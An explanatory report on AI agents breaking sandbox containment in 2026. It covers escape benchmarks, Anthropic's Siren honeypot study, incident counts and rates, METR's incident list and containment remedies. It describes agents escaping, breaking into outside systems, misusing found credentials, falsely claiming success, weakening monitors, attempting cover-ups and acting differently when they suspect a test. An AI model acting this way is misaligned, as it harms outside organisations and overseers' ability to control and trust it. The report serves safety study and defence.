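An escape test is dangerous if an agent that escapes can reach a real system. Marchand and colleagues avoided this by running a deliberately weakened container inside a virtual machine with no known flaws. To pass, the agent must retrieve the flag, a file on the virtual machine that is inaccessible from inside the container. The scoring software accepts only the exact flag, because some models falsely report success. DeepSeek-R1 did this in 86.7% of the failed runs the researchers checked.

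This design protects the host but not the internet, since the containers had an outside connection.

The benchmark has 18 tasks. Four involve Kubernetes and similar software for managing many containers. Eight involve a single container's settings or the programs that run it, including the runc flaws published in 2019 and 2024. The other six involve the kernel. Security experts rated the tasks from 1 to 5 for difficulty, and a professional would need less than ten minutes for the easiest and up to two hours for the hardest. The researchers tell the agent that it is in a container and must get out, but not which weakness they planted. Unlike in ExploitGym, every task has a working reference solution, so an agent can't fail because the task is impossible.

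During development, models found four ways to escape that the researchers had not planned. Two used default login details left in the outer virtual machine, and two used a different kernel flaw from the intended one. The researchers closed these routes. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* cites one of these cases as a sign that gaps appear easily even when a security-conscious team builds the sandbox.

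### Success rates

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, with five attempts at each task. They later added newer models and raised the token limit per run from 2.5 million to 100 million. The table gives overall results for nine of the models. The last four figures are calculated from the number of failures in 90 runs.

| Model | Token limit per run | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
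| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |

The paper's update gives Opus 4.5 a higher rate of 56%, possibly because it leaves out runs that technical errors interrupted.

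In the first round, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs at level 3 and in none at the harder levels 4 and 5. Judging by their overall scores, they solved almost every run at the two easiest levels, which consist mostly of configuration mistakes. Many runs cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to try repeatedly.

By April 2026, less than five months after the release of Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once in five attempts, and Marchand and colleagues called the public benchmark saturated. The higher token limit explains part of the improvement, because success had risen steadily with the limit in the first round. In all 14 of its failed runs, Mythos Preview crashed its own sandbox while trying to break out. The researchers count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's run.

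A model can score low for reasons other than a lack of skill. GPT-5.2 gave up early in 92.3% of its failed runs and often wrote that it needed authorisation to continue, while Opus 4.5 never gave up early. When the researchers told the models which weakness to look for, Opus 4.5's success rate on the harder tasks roughly doubled, but GPT-5's hardly changed. Finding the weakness was therefore a large part of the difficulty for Opus 4.5, but apparently not for GPT-5.

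### What the benchmark leaves out

Every task contains a weakness that was already public, and some of the kernel flaws date from 2016 and 2017. A perfect score therefore shows only that a model can escape a badly configured or unpatched container. The benchmark excludes attacks on the hypervisor and has no defenders watching for intrusions. Marchand and colleagues warn against treating the scores as the likelihood of a break-in on a defended system. The benchmark also can't show that a well-maintained sandbox is safe, because it doesn't test whether models can discover zero-days, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

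The scores also measure only capability, since the prompt tells the model that it may do anything necessary to escape. The public tasks are saturated, so they can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. AISI keeps a private set for its own use.

SandboxEscapeBench compares models in weakened containers, so it doesn't measure how much safer a microVM is than a container. Rashidi notes that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark.

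### Anthropic's Siren study

In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) tested what Claude models do when a routine job would be easier to finish from outside the sandbox. They built 26 weakened sandboxes, ranging from light restrictions to full virtual machines. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), each has a configuration error or a publicly known flaw that is easy to find. This reduces the effect of skill on the results.

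The model receives an ordinary system-administration task, which in some scenarios it cannot complete inside the sandbox. A honeypot, or bait, is placed outside the sandbox. It may be an important file, a login credential or a service that imitates the internet. The accompanying text may include instructions to search thoroughly or emphasis on the job's urgency, but never permission to leave. Anthropic used Claude to write and try out these texts, and AI judges removed any that seemed unrealistic or authorised an exit. Combining these elements produced more than 1,700 scenarios. All of them ran without the safeguards of Anthropic's products, inside a second, hardened sandbox with no internet connection.

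Anthropic counted three outcomes: looking outside the sandbox or trying to reach something there, using the bait, and using the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. It calls the last outcome misaligned use. The rates were 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the four newest models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2). Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes a typical case, in which the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, treating this as allowed by its task.

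*Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) wrongly reports these figures as the share of tests in which models tried to get out. 杨 (2026) notes in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* that the newest models looked or reached outside far more often, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. That range is closer to an escape rate, although it includes failed attempts. The newest models therefore still crossed the boundary fairly readily but seldom misused what they found.

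Anthropic can't fully explain Mythos 5.2's improvement. It had added training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but it doesn't think this accounts for the whole change.

### What raised and lowered the rates

The wording of the task seems to have affected whether models left the sandbox. O'Rahilly and Kaviani removed different parts of the tempting text and ran the scenarios again. HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説* reports that phrases urging a wide and thorough search may have led the models to leave. People often give an agent such instructions without meaning to let it search other systems.

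Models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when Anthropic described the sandbox in their instructions and added six rules, including a ban on using credentials unrelated to the task and an order to stop and report any missing access. With these rules, the newest models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. A reduction of at least 68% implies that Mythos 5 had reached outside in at least about three-quarters of scenarios without the rules.

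In Anthropic's incident tests, reminders given during an attack soon lost their effect on Mythos 5. The Siren result supports stating limits early, but it doesn't show that a model would keep following them over a run of several days.

When Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting a flaw in the sandbox, the share of scenarios in which they reached outside fell by 7 to 33 percentage points. A second tool let a model see whether another model had already reported the flaw. With both tools, the newest models reached outside in 1.1% to 10% of scenarios. Like Anthropic's earlier experiment with a penalty-free way to end a task, this suggests that agents are less likely to break out if they have an acceptable alternative.

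The third measure was auto mode, a filter in Anthropic's products that checks each command before it runs. With the rules, reporting tools and filter together, misaligned use fell to zero in five of the six models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents* reports that two models completed about 9% fewer tasks as a result. Anthropic cautions that these measures don't replace patching and correct configuration.

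### When models suspect a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In the Siren scenarios, the four newest models mentioned 43% to 67% of the time in their reasoning that they might be in a test, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The models that behaved best were also the most likely to suspect a test. Anthropic says it can't tell whether suspicion made them more careful or whether training produced both traits.

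The models' written suspicions that they were being tested probably can't explain the whole improvement. If models never misused the bait when they mentioned a test, all of Mythos 5's misuse would have occurred in the other scenarios, at a rate of no more than about 40%. A newer model that mentioned a test in 67% of scenarios, and otherwise behaved like Mythos 5, would then misuse the bait about 13% of the time, roughly eight times the highest rate among the newest models. This estimate assumes that suspicion didn't arise mainly in the most tempting scenarios, and it ignores unwritten suspicion.

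Models may often suspect they are being tested without writing it down. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity in a separate set of behavioural tests and found that awareness of being tested seemed to influence a meaningful choice in 43% of transcripts. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company didn't report whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

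Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and sometimes added one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single environment. Still, only the added line differed between conditions, so the result gives some reason to suspect that honeypots understate how often the newest models would misbehave in real use.

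OpenAI found the opposite pattern in its own models. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations in real use of Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

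The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than knowing it was a test. Models that correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought it measured resistance to prompt injection succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they treated the warnings as an attacker's instructions. In a follow-up experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong objective shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. They caution that the test cases only approximately matched real ones.

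This may also explain peralice's result. The added line said that the benchmark measured agent behaviour, which hints at the right answer, so Fable 5.2 may have been responding to that hint as much as to being told it was in a test.

Suspicion could therefore raise or lower the Siren rates. A model may leave the bait alone if it guesses that it is being tested for restraint, or see no harm in taking it if it thinks nothing is real. Oscar O'Rahilly said that other Anthropic experiments suggested Claude may follow restrictions better when it believes a situation is real. In Anthropic's simulations of its own incidents, models likewise did serious harm only after describing part of the environment as fake. Still, peralice's experiment is a reason not to treat a rate near 1% as an upper limit for the newest models.

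Testers can try to hide that a run is a test, but this is getting harder. OpenAI says that each generation of models is better at noticing artificial details, such as inconsistent replies from simulated tools, even in scenarios based on real conversations. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an agent that identified the institute by name from inside a sandbox, despite measures meant to prevent this. Comparing how models behave in tests and in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, at least shows how large the difference is without requiring testers to hide the test perfectly.

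### Which results can be compared

Comparisons between the six models in Siren are the most useful, because all six faced the same kinds of scenarios. Siren's rates can't be combined with those from SandboxEscapeBench to estimate the chance of an escape, because the tests have no models in common and one measures capability while the other measures propensity.

Even tests of propensity can give very different numbers. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in Anthropic's simulated programming jobs, but it misused the bait in 12.7% of Siren scenarios. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos 5.1 on both tests, so the ranking of those two models is more reliable than either rate. OpenAI published no absolute rate for its propensity test, so its results can't be compared with those of the other two. Rashidi cites another study in which agents took harmless but out-of-scope actions up to 17.1% of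 the time. Such actions don't necessarily cross a sandbox boundary, so that figure isn't an escape rate.

Anthropic has also searched for escapes in evaluations not designed to provoke them, by running automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal tests of unreleased models. In the runs that used its own sandbox software, it found no case in which a model broke through the boundary to reach something outside. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic did not publish the number of runs or mistakes, so the search can't be used to calculate a rate. Configuration mistakes were also the weaknesses that models exploited most easily in SandboxEscapeBench.

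## How often AI agents break containment, and how far the counts can be trusted

Siren and SandboxEscapeBench tested agents in sandboxes that researchers had deliberately weakened. The 2026 incidents happened during tests with other aims, so they can give a rough idea of how often agents cause a containment failure when nobody has deliberately left a way out. Of the organisations that disclosed an attack on outsiders, only Anthropic and AISI published exact figures for both the number of cases and the number of runs, which are needed to calculate a rate.

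### Rates from Anthropic's and AISI's figures

In July Anthropic found six runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model broke into an outside organisation's systems, a rate of about 1 in 23,500. If p is this rate and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one case in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Under the same conditions, that probability is about 99% for 100,000 further runs and about 4% for 1,000. A small tester could therefore work for a long time without seeing a case, while a large developer with the same set-up should expect at least one.

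Six cases are too few for a precise rate. The 95% interval runs from about 1 in 51,000 to 1 in 10,800; a range calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. At the low end, the probability of at least one case in 100,000 runs drops to 86%. Four of the six runs attacked the same company in the same exercise. Counting those four as one incident gives 3 in 141,006, or about 1 in 47,000.

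In August, Anthropic found a seventh run in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic has not published the size of that set, so adding the seventh run to the six would not give a correct rate.

AISI's rate is far higher. Its agents took out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%.

| Runs counted | Cases | Runs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July review | 6 | 141,006 | 0.0043% | 0.0020% to 0.0093% |
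| AISI, all models | 10 | 122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |
| AISI, Claude Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| AISI, five other models | 0 | 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which works better than the textbook formula when cases are few. They assume that the runs were independent, but AISI's were not. If the runs had been independent, and Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to go out of scope, a gap this wide would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. The zero for the other five models doesn't rule out a true rate of several per cent, which could easily produce no cases in 44 runs.

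### Why the two rates differ so much

AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's. An observed rate depends on how often a run gives the agent both an opening and a reason to use it, how often the agent then acts, and how often that action is detected. All of AISI's agents had open internet access and a hard task, and some wrongly believed that they could not succeed within their scope. Anthropic's 141,006 runs covered many exercises, and a model that found the flag inside the simulated network had no reason to look further. All else being equal, this difference in conditions would explain the gap if about 1 in 1,900 of Anthropic's runs had offered conditions like AISI's. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this.

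The mix of models also differed. Mythos 5, the model most prone to such behaviour, accounted for 35% of AISI's runs. Anthropic has not said how many of its 141,006 runs used each model, so Mythos 5's rates in the two settings can't be compared.

The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access, while AISI included failed attempts. Including failures can raise a count considerably. In Mythos Preview's training, attempts to get around network restrictions were five times as common as successes. Some cases stop short of an attempt, and whether they count depends on the definition. For example, Hindustan Times reports that an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

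The choice of denominator can change the rate even more. Dividing the seven known runs by the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's later search gives about 1 in 69 million. Counting only the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access gives about 1 in 1.3 million. Anthropic doesn't present either figure as a rate, and neither would be very useful as one, because most of those transcripts came from work that had little in common with the exercises that went wrong.

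### Runs that influence one another

AISI's 122 runs were not independent, meaning that the result of one could change the chances in another. Later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left on GitHub, and AISI says that the 19 out-of-scope actions "were not separate incidents". The runs therefore contain less information than 122 independent ones would, and the true uncertainty is wider than the interval of 4.5% to 14.4%.

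How much wider the interval should be depends on how strongly the runs affected one another, which AISI has not estimated. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 61 independent ones, for example, the interval would be about 3.6% to 17.8%. Anthropic's agents did not communicate, but its four runs against one company shared a model, an exercise and a misleading company name, so they were not independent either.

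In the most extreme case, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, out of the "tens of thousands" that the company launched in its July experiments. That is between 0.7% and 7%. But if one agent had not shared the credentials it found, the number might have been close to zero. When agents can share discoveries, an average rate is a poor forecast, because many test campaigns may produce no cases and one may produce hundreds. The formula for 100,000 runs would then overstate the chance of any case occurring and would not account for how many could occur together.

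### Cases that nobody found or reported

Anthropic says that before July it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If Anthropic had reviewed a random tenth of the 141,006 runs, it would have had a 53% chance of picking none of the six. With a sample of one in a hundred, the chance would have been 94%. Anthropic has not published the size of its samples, but at rates like these a company could review transcripts regularly and honestly believe that nothing had happened.

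Several of the known cases were found only because another organisation had disclosed one. OpenAI's announcement, for example, prompted Anthropic's review. The two victims that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing. AISI detected its own incident, but it is still checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

A full search can also miss cases. If Anthropic's July search found only half of them, the true rate would be twice the observed rate, or about 1 in 11,750. Anthropic's larger search found the four known incidents again, but that is weak evidence that it would detect a different kind of case. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. If so, the share of cases that searches find may be falling.

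Disclosure has also been largely voluntary, so a company that searches thoroughly and publishes the results can look worse than one that does neither. In September Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing findings about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what to report and when. That should make its figures easier to compare over time, but they would be comparable with other companies' figures only if those companies used similar criteria.

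### METR's list of 44 incidents

The most carefully documented list of incidents is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which contains 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR compiled it for a study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment period ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so the list predates the summer's break-ins.

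The total of 44 cases often quoted alongside those break-ins covers more than sandbox escapes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that it also includes agents gaining extra privileges, invented results and attempted cover-ups. METR scores each case for how far the agent went beyond its scope and how much it deceived people, and 25 of the 44 involve both.

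METR drew the cases from three sources:

- Its own capability tests supplied 18. METR had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and picked the most interesting after a quick review.
- Public documents supplied 24, which an AI agent helped to find. Anthropic's system cards account for 21 of them, including 13 from the card for Mythos Preview, and an OpenAI blog post for the other three.
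- Companies taking part in the study shared two anonymously.

Nearly half of the list therefore comes from Anthropic's safety reports. The simpler explanation is that Anthropic publishes more detail about individual cases, though its agents may misbehave more than others. METR included public incidents only if the source described them in enough detail, which favours companies that publish detailed reports. It also left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so results like Siren's would not appear.

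No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from the logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. But an agent that had successfully hidden its actions would have been much less likely to make the list. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

### Public incident databases

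Public databases cover much more than containment failures. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the human-edited AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Only 11 of these belong to its group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, including a phishing operation that used Google's Gemini and a Meta support bot that helped attackers take over Instagram accounts. Several agent cases from late July missed the cutoff.

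Atherton warns against using the groups to measure how often harm occurs. The batch contains many incidents from Kosovo, for example, because he noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and then searched the local press for earlier ones. Some additions describe events from years before. A jump in new entries may therefore reflect an editor's recent research.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) draws on reports from the AI Incident Database, which the tracker classifies using language models. It therefore has the same gaps as the database and doesn't provide an independent check on the total.

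The OECD's AI incidents monitor, which is built automatically from news articles, held about 18,700 incidents and hazards in autumn 2026. It is meant to combine articles about the same event, but it created six separate entries about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents between 21 and 31 July. The first was *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). Another, *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), dates the attack to 22 July, more than a week after it had ended. Wrong dates like this may make it harder for software to recognise duplicates. The AI Incident Database covers the whole episode in one record.

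The duplication continued in August, when another OECD entry, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), combined the OpenAI and Anthropic cases with those at Meta and Moonshot. The OECD also logged a news story about a different organisation's incident count as a separate incident, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

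That story was about the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, with funding from AISI. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, nearly double the number in June. It collects them from posts on X, mostly by software developers, and counts lying and ignoring instructions as well as escaping control. Many incidents are never posted about, so the total is probably too low. But the number of posts also depends on how many developers use agents and how interested they are in the subject, and the Hugging Face attack was major news in July.

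The July increase also looks much smaller next to March. Hindustan Times quotes the Centre's figures of 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August and 10.5 a day at the previous peak in March. Over 30 days, that is about 339 and 315 incidents, a difference chance alone could easily produce. The increase since June is too large to dismiss as chance, but the figures don't show a steady climb through the year.

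### What a rising count can show

Agents under test attacked or broke into outsiders' systems in at least nine separate disclosed incidents between January and October 2026: four at Anthropic, two at OpenAI, and one each at Meta, AISI and Trajectory Labs. This count is a minimum, and it covers only a small group of organisations that looked for such incidents and published what they found. It is still enough to show that these failures are not a one-off, and Anthropic's rate suggests that a developer running tens of thousands of similar tests should have expected some.

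The figures don't show how often AI agents break containment in general or in ordinary use. Nearly all of these incidents come from cybersecurity tests with safeguards switched off, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The high percentages from Anthropic's simulations don't show this either, because the company designed those scenarios to provoke the behaviour.

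Searching for incidents clearly explains part of the summer's surge. Anthropic's four incidents took place between January and July, but all became public within six weeks. Use was also growing. Anthropic says that by April its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown its traditional methods of access control and monitoring. If a company doubles its runs and the rate of incidents per run stays the same, it should expect twice as many incidents.

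The rate per run may also have changed, but the direction is unclear. More capable models can carry out attacks that earlier ones could not, and AISI had never before seen an agent target real people in this way. But Anthropic's newest models misbehaved less than Mythos 5 in its tests. In the OECD's monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news while attracting more attention.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to apply the same search to each month's transcripts and know how many runs took place that month. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts comes closest, but the company has not published a monthly breakdown. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log agent incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. Those logs would show a trend only if companies also recorded the runs in which nothing went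 wrong.

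## What the cases show about the reliability of containment

Nobody can give a single failure rate for containment, but the cases show where it tends to fail. The table compares six of them. It leaves out ROME, because the team behind it published too little, and the coding assistants, because most of their escapes were demonstrations by researchers.

| Case | Intended containment | Kind of failure | New flaw needed? | Who noticed | Delay before the operator knew | Harm outside the test |
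|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Container | Management service left open | No | OpenAI | Not published | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A few approved online services | Escape, on a tester's instruction | Unclear | The researcher it emailed | Not published | Exploit details posted in public |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No direct internet access | Escape through the package proxy | Yes | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days from the start of the break-in | Stolen credentials, source code and some private data |
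| Anthropic's four incidents | No internet access | Connection left open by mistake | No | Anthropic, searching its records | Up to about 7 months | Break-ins at several organisations, a deleted account |
| AISI | Virtual machines, with the internet open on purpose | Misuse of permitted access | No | A student, then AISI | 3 days | Attempts to deceive developers, limited effects |
| Trajectory Labs | Web access, later with one site blocked | Misuse, then escape | No | Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs | Until the next morning | Impersonation and unwanted traffic |

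In five of the six cases, at least some of the agents had a task that they could not finish or believed they could not finish. In the sixth, a tester had told the model to escape. These cases don't prove that impossible tasks cause escapes, since agents also fail many tests without escaping. But unsolved tasks dominated the message board in ExploitGym, which also suggests a link.

Operators also tended to trust network settings they had not tested. OpenAI did not know in 2024 that its container service would accept o1's requests, and Anthropic told its models they were offline without checking every route. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, recommends assuming that an agent can reach the whole internet until the containment is shown to prevent it.

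Detection usually came late. The earliest file OpenAI has found from its agents on the package proxy dates from 20 April, almost twelve weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs during that time.

Other features of the Hugging Face attack were less typical. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems while working alone, without a message board. Trajectory Labs' agents misbehaved with the developer's protections switched on. None of the detailed accounts describes an agent defeating a hypervisor. OpenAI's agents took full control of virtual machines from the inside but reached the internet through the proxy.

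### Why stacked layers can fail together

Engineers stack layers of protection so that a single failure does not let anything out. Suppose a sandbox has three layers and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, meaning that one does not make the others more likely, all three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

A single event could also defeat all three layers at once, which reliability engineers call a common-cause failure. If c is the probability of that event and p is each layer's own failure rate, the whole sandbox fails with probability c + (1 − c)p³. With c at 0.1% and p the same as before, the result is 0.001001, or about one in a thousand. This is roughly a thousand times the failure probability in the first calculation.

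Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Making each layer ten times more reliable, or adding a fourth layer that the same event could defeat, would barely change the total risk. Halving the probability of the shared cause would almost halve it. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real sandbox, so the numbers are only an illustration.

OpenAI's package proxy was this kind of shared point of failure. On 9 July, the separate network controls worked as an independent layer should and stopped an agent that had already taken over its virtual machine. But every container could reach the proxy, and the proxy could reach the internet, so compromising it defeated both the separation between agents and the block on outside connections.

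A second copy of the proxy would not have been an independent layer either, because two copies of the same software normally have the same flaws. OpenAI had more than one installation, and by 17 June agents were exchanging messages on another one.

A testing firm that works for several developers can cause containment failures at more than one of them, as Irregular did at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. One error in a test scenario affects every customer that uses that scenario.

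In Anthropic's incidents, the false belief that the models were offline affected the network, the models and the monitor, which were three different kinds of protection. The open connection removed the network barrier. Being told they were offline also gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated, which weakened the restraint that safety training was supposed to provide. The monitor that Anthropic later ran on the Mythos 5 transcript also treated everything as simulated. The false belief was only part of the cause, because Mythos 5 often continued even when Anthropic gave it evidence that its target was real.

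The formula covers only failures that happen by chance, but an agent searches for weaknesses and can use what it learns from one layer against the next. The formula also leaves out how long a fault lasts. If a test environment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having an open connection, then 100,000 runs in that environment are either all exposed or all closed. Many runs without an incident are weak evidence that the connection is closed, since most agents never look for one.

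### Is the problem only carelessness?

There is good evidence from the 2026 cases for the view that properly configured sandboxes have held and that the remedy is simply to take more care. AISI's virtual machines protected its other systems, Modal's platform kept its customers apart even after agents had taken over one customer's application, and Trajectory Labs' offline environments also held. In four of the six cases in the table, the agents did not need a new flaw.

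McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, sees the Hugging Face attack as mainly a matter of containment and thinks long-established basic security practices still decide the outcome. He points out that in the first three incidents Anthropic disclosed, the models got into their victims' systems through ordinary security flaws such as weak passwords and reused credentials.

Anthropic once took a similar position in a letter to the US Congress, which called its incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints that quotation from a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who notes that the company later walked the letter back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. By 31 August, Anthropic was describing the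 incidents as both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems.

The carelessness argument is weak because configuration is part of reliability. When an agent attacks an outsider's server, the harm is the same even if a correctly configured sandbox would have stopped it. Mistakes are also hard to eliminate. OpenAI explains that gaps can come from human error, from several unrelated changes over days or weeks, or from an engineer who doesn't realise that a system matters for security. A sandbox that passes its checks may therefore be open a month later. Even SandboxEscapeBench, which security specialists built, had escape routes they had not planned.

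The argument can also become circular. If people call a sandbox "properly configured" only when nothing gets out of it, no escape could count against properly configured sandboxes. In a fair test, researchers would fix the configuration in advance, let strong agents search for unknown flaws, and publish the result whatever it was. SandboxEscapeBench comes closest, but the weaknesses in its sandboxes were deliberate and already public.

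The Hugging Face attack is the clearest counterexample. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited at least four previously unknown flaws in the proxy software between 26 June and 13 July. Installing patches promptly would not have stopped them, because no patches existed for these flaws. The company rebuilt the proxy to deal with the first flaw, but the agents were back on the internet less than two days later.

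Still, OpenAI's design made those flaws far more useful to the agents than they had to be, because it let many agents share one login and gave the proxy a route to the open internet. OpenAI says its controls balanced security against usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time. A separate firewall that let the proxy contact only a few approved software registries would probably have stopped much of the attack, even with the zero-days. The Linux flaw that agents used on 19 July was already public.

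Carelessness explains most of the cases but not the most damaging one. More careful configuration would prevent many failures, and designing systems on the assumption that some component will fail would limit others. Neither measure would change what agents try to do. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

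### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Denying outbound access by default has the most direct support. OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent that had already got past the inner layers of containment, whereas Trajectory Labs' attempts to block one website at a time kept failing. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a related approach in voluntary guidance of 16 October. They urge operators to test their controls before use and to send any network traffic an agent needs through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. That gateway would be a shared service, like OpenAI's proxy, so it needs strict limits on what it can contact.

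Cutting off internet access makes tests less realistic. A human attacker can look up documentation and download tools, so an agent that can't may seem less capable than it is. Some tests become impossible to run. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic temporarily stopped many of its evaluations with internet access. Cutting the connection can also create the conditions for an escape attempt. OpenAI's spreadsheet task in May was unsolvable because the agent could not reach the files online. Operators who close the network need to put everything the task requires inside the sandbox first.

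The evidence for virtual machines is mostly an absence of failures. The agents usually had an easier way out, so they had little reason to attack a hypervisor, and human attackers have broken hypervisors before. Virtual machines also add a startup delay, and how much it matters depends on the work. A programmer whose assistant starts a new sandbox for every short command would notice a few hundred milliseconds, but that delay hardly matters in an evaluation that lasts for hours. Even at half a second each, starting a microVM for all 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review would take less than 20 hours of machine time.

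Live monitoring can shorten an incident. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July. The evidence that monitoring could prevent incidents is weaker, because OpenAI and Anthropic tested their new monitors on incidents they already knew about. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that two of OpenAI's agents weakened parts of an internal monitoring system during coding tasks in October. Monitoring therefore needs protection from the agents it covers, and it can't replace a containment boundary.

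Monitoring uses computing power and interrupts research. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reports that OpenAI now monitors its models broadly, including inside the company, which OpenAI says takes substantial computation. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the same amount of computation may provide less protection with newer models. False alarms add delays because OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity behind any severe alert they can't quickly rule out.

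Making tasks solvable addresses the reason many agents had for leaving their sandboxes. The best experimental evidence is for a slightly different measure, giving the agent an acceptable way to stop. Anthropic's experiment with its research model and the reporting tools in Siren both suggest that this works. These results come from Anthropic's own models, and nobody has published a similar experiment with OpenAI's agents.

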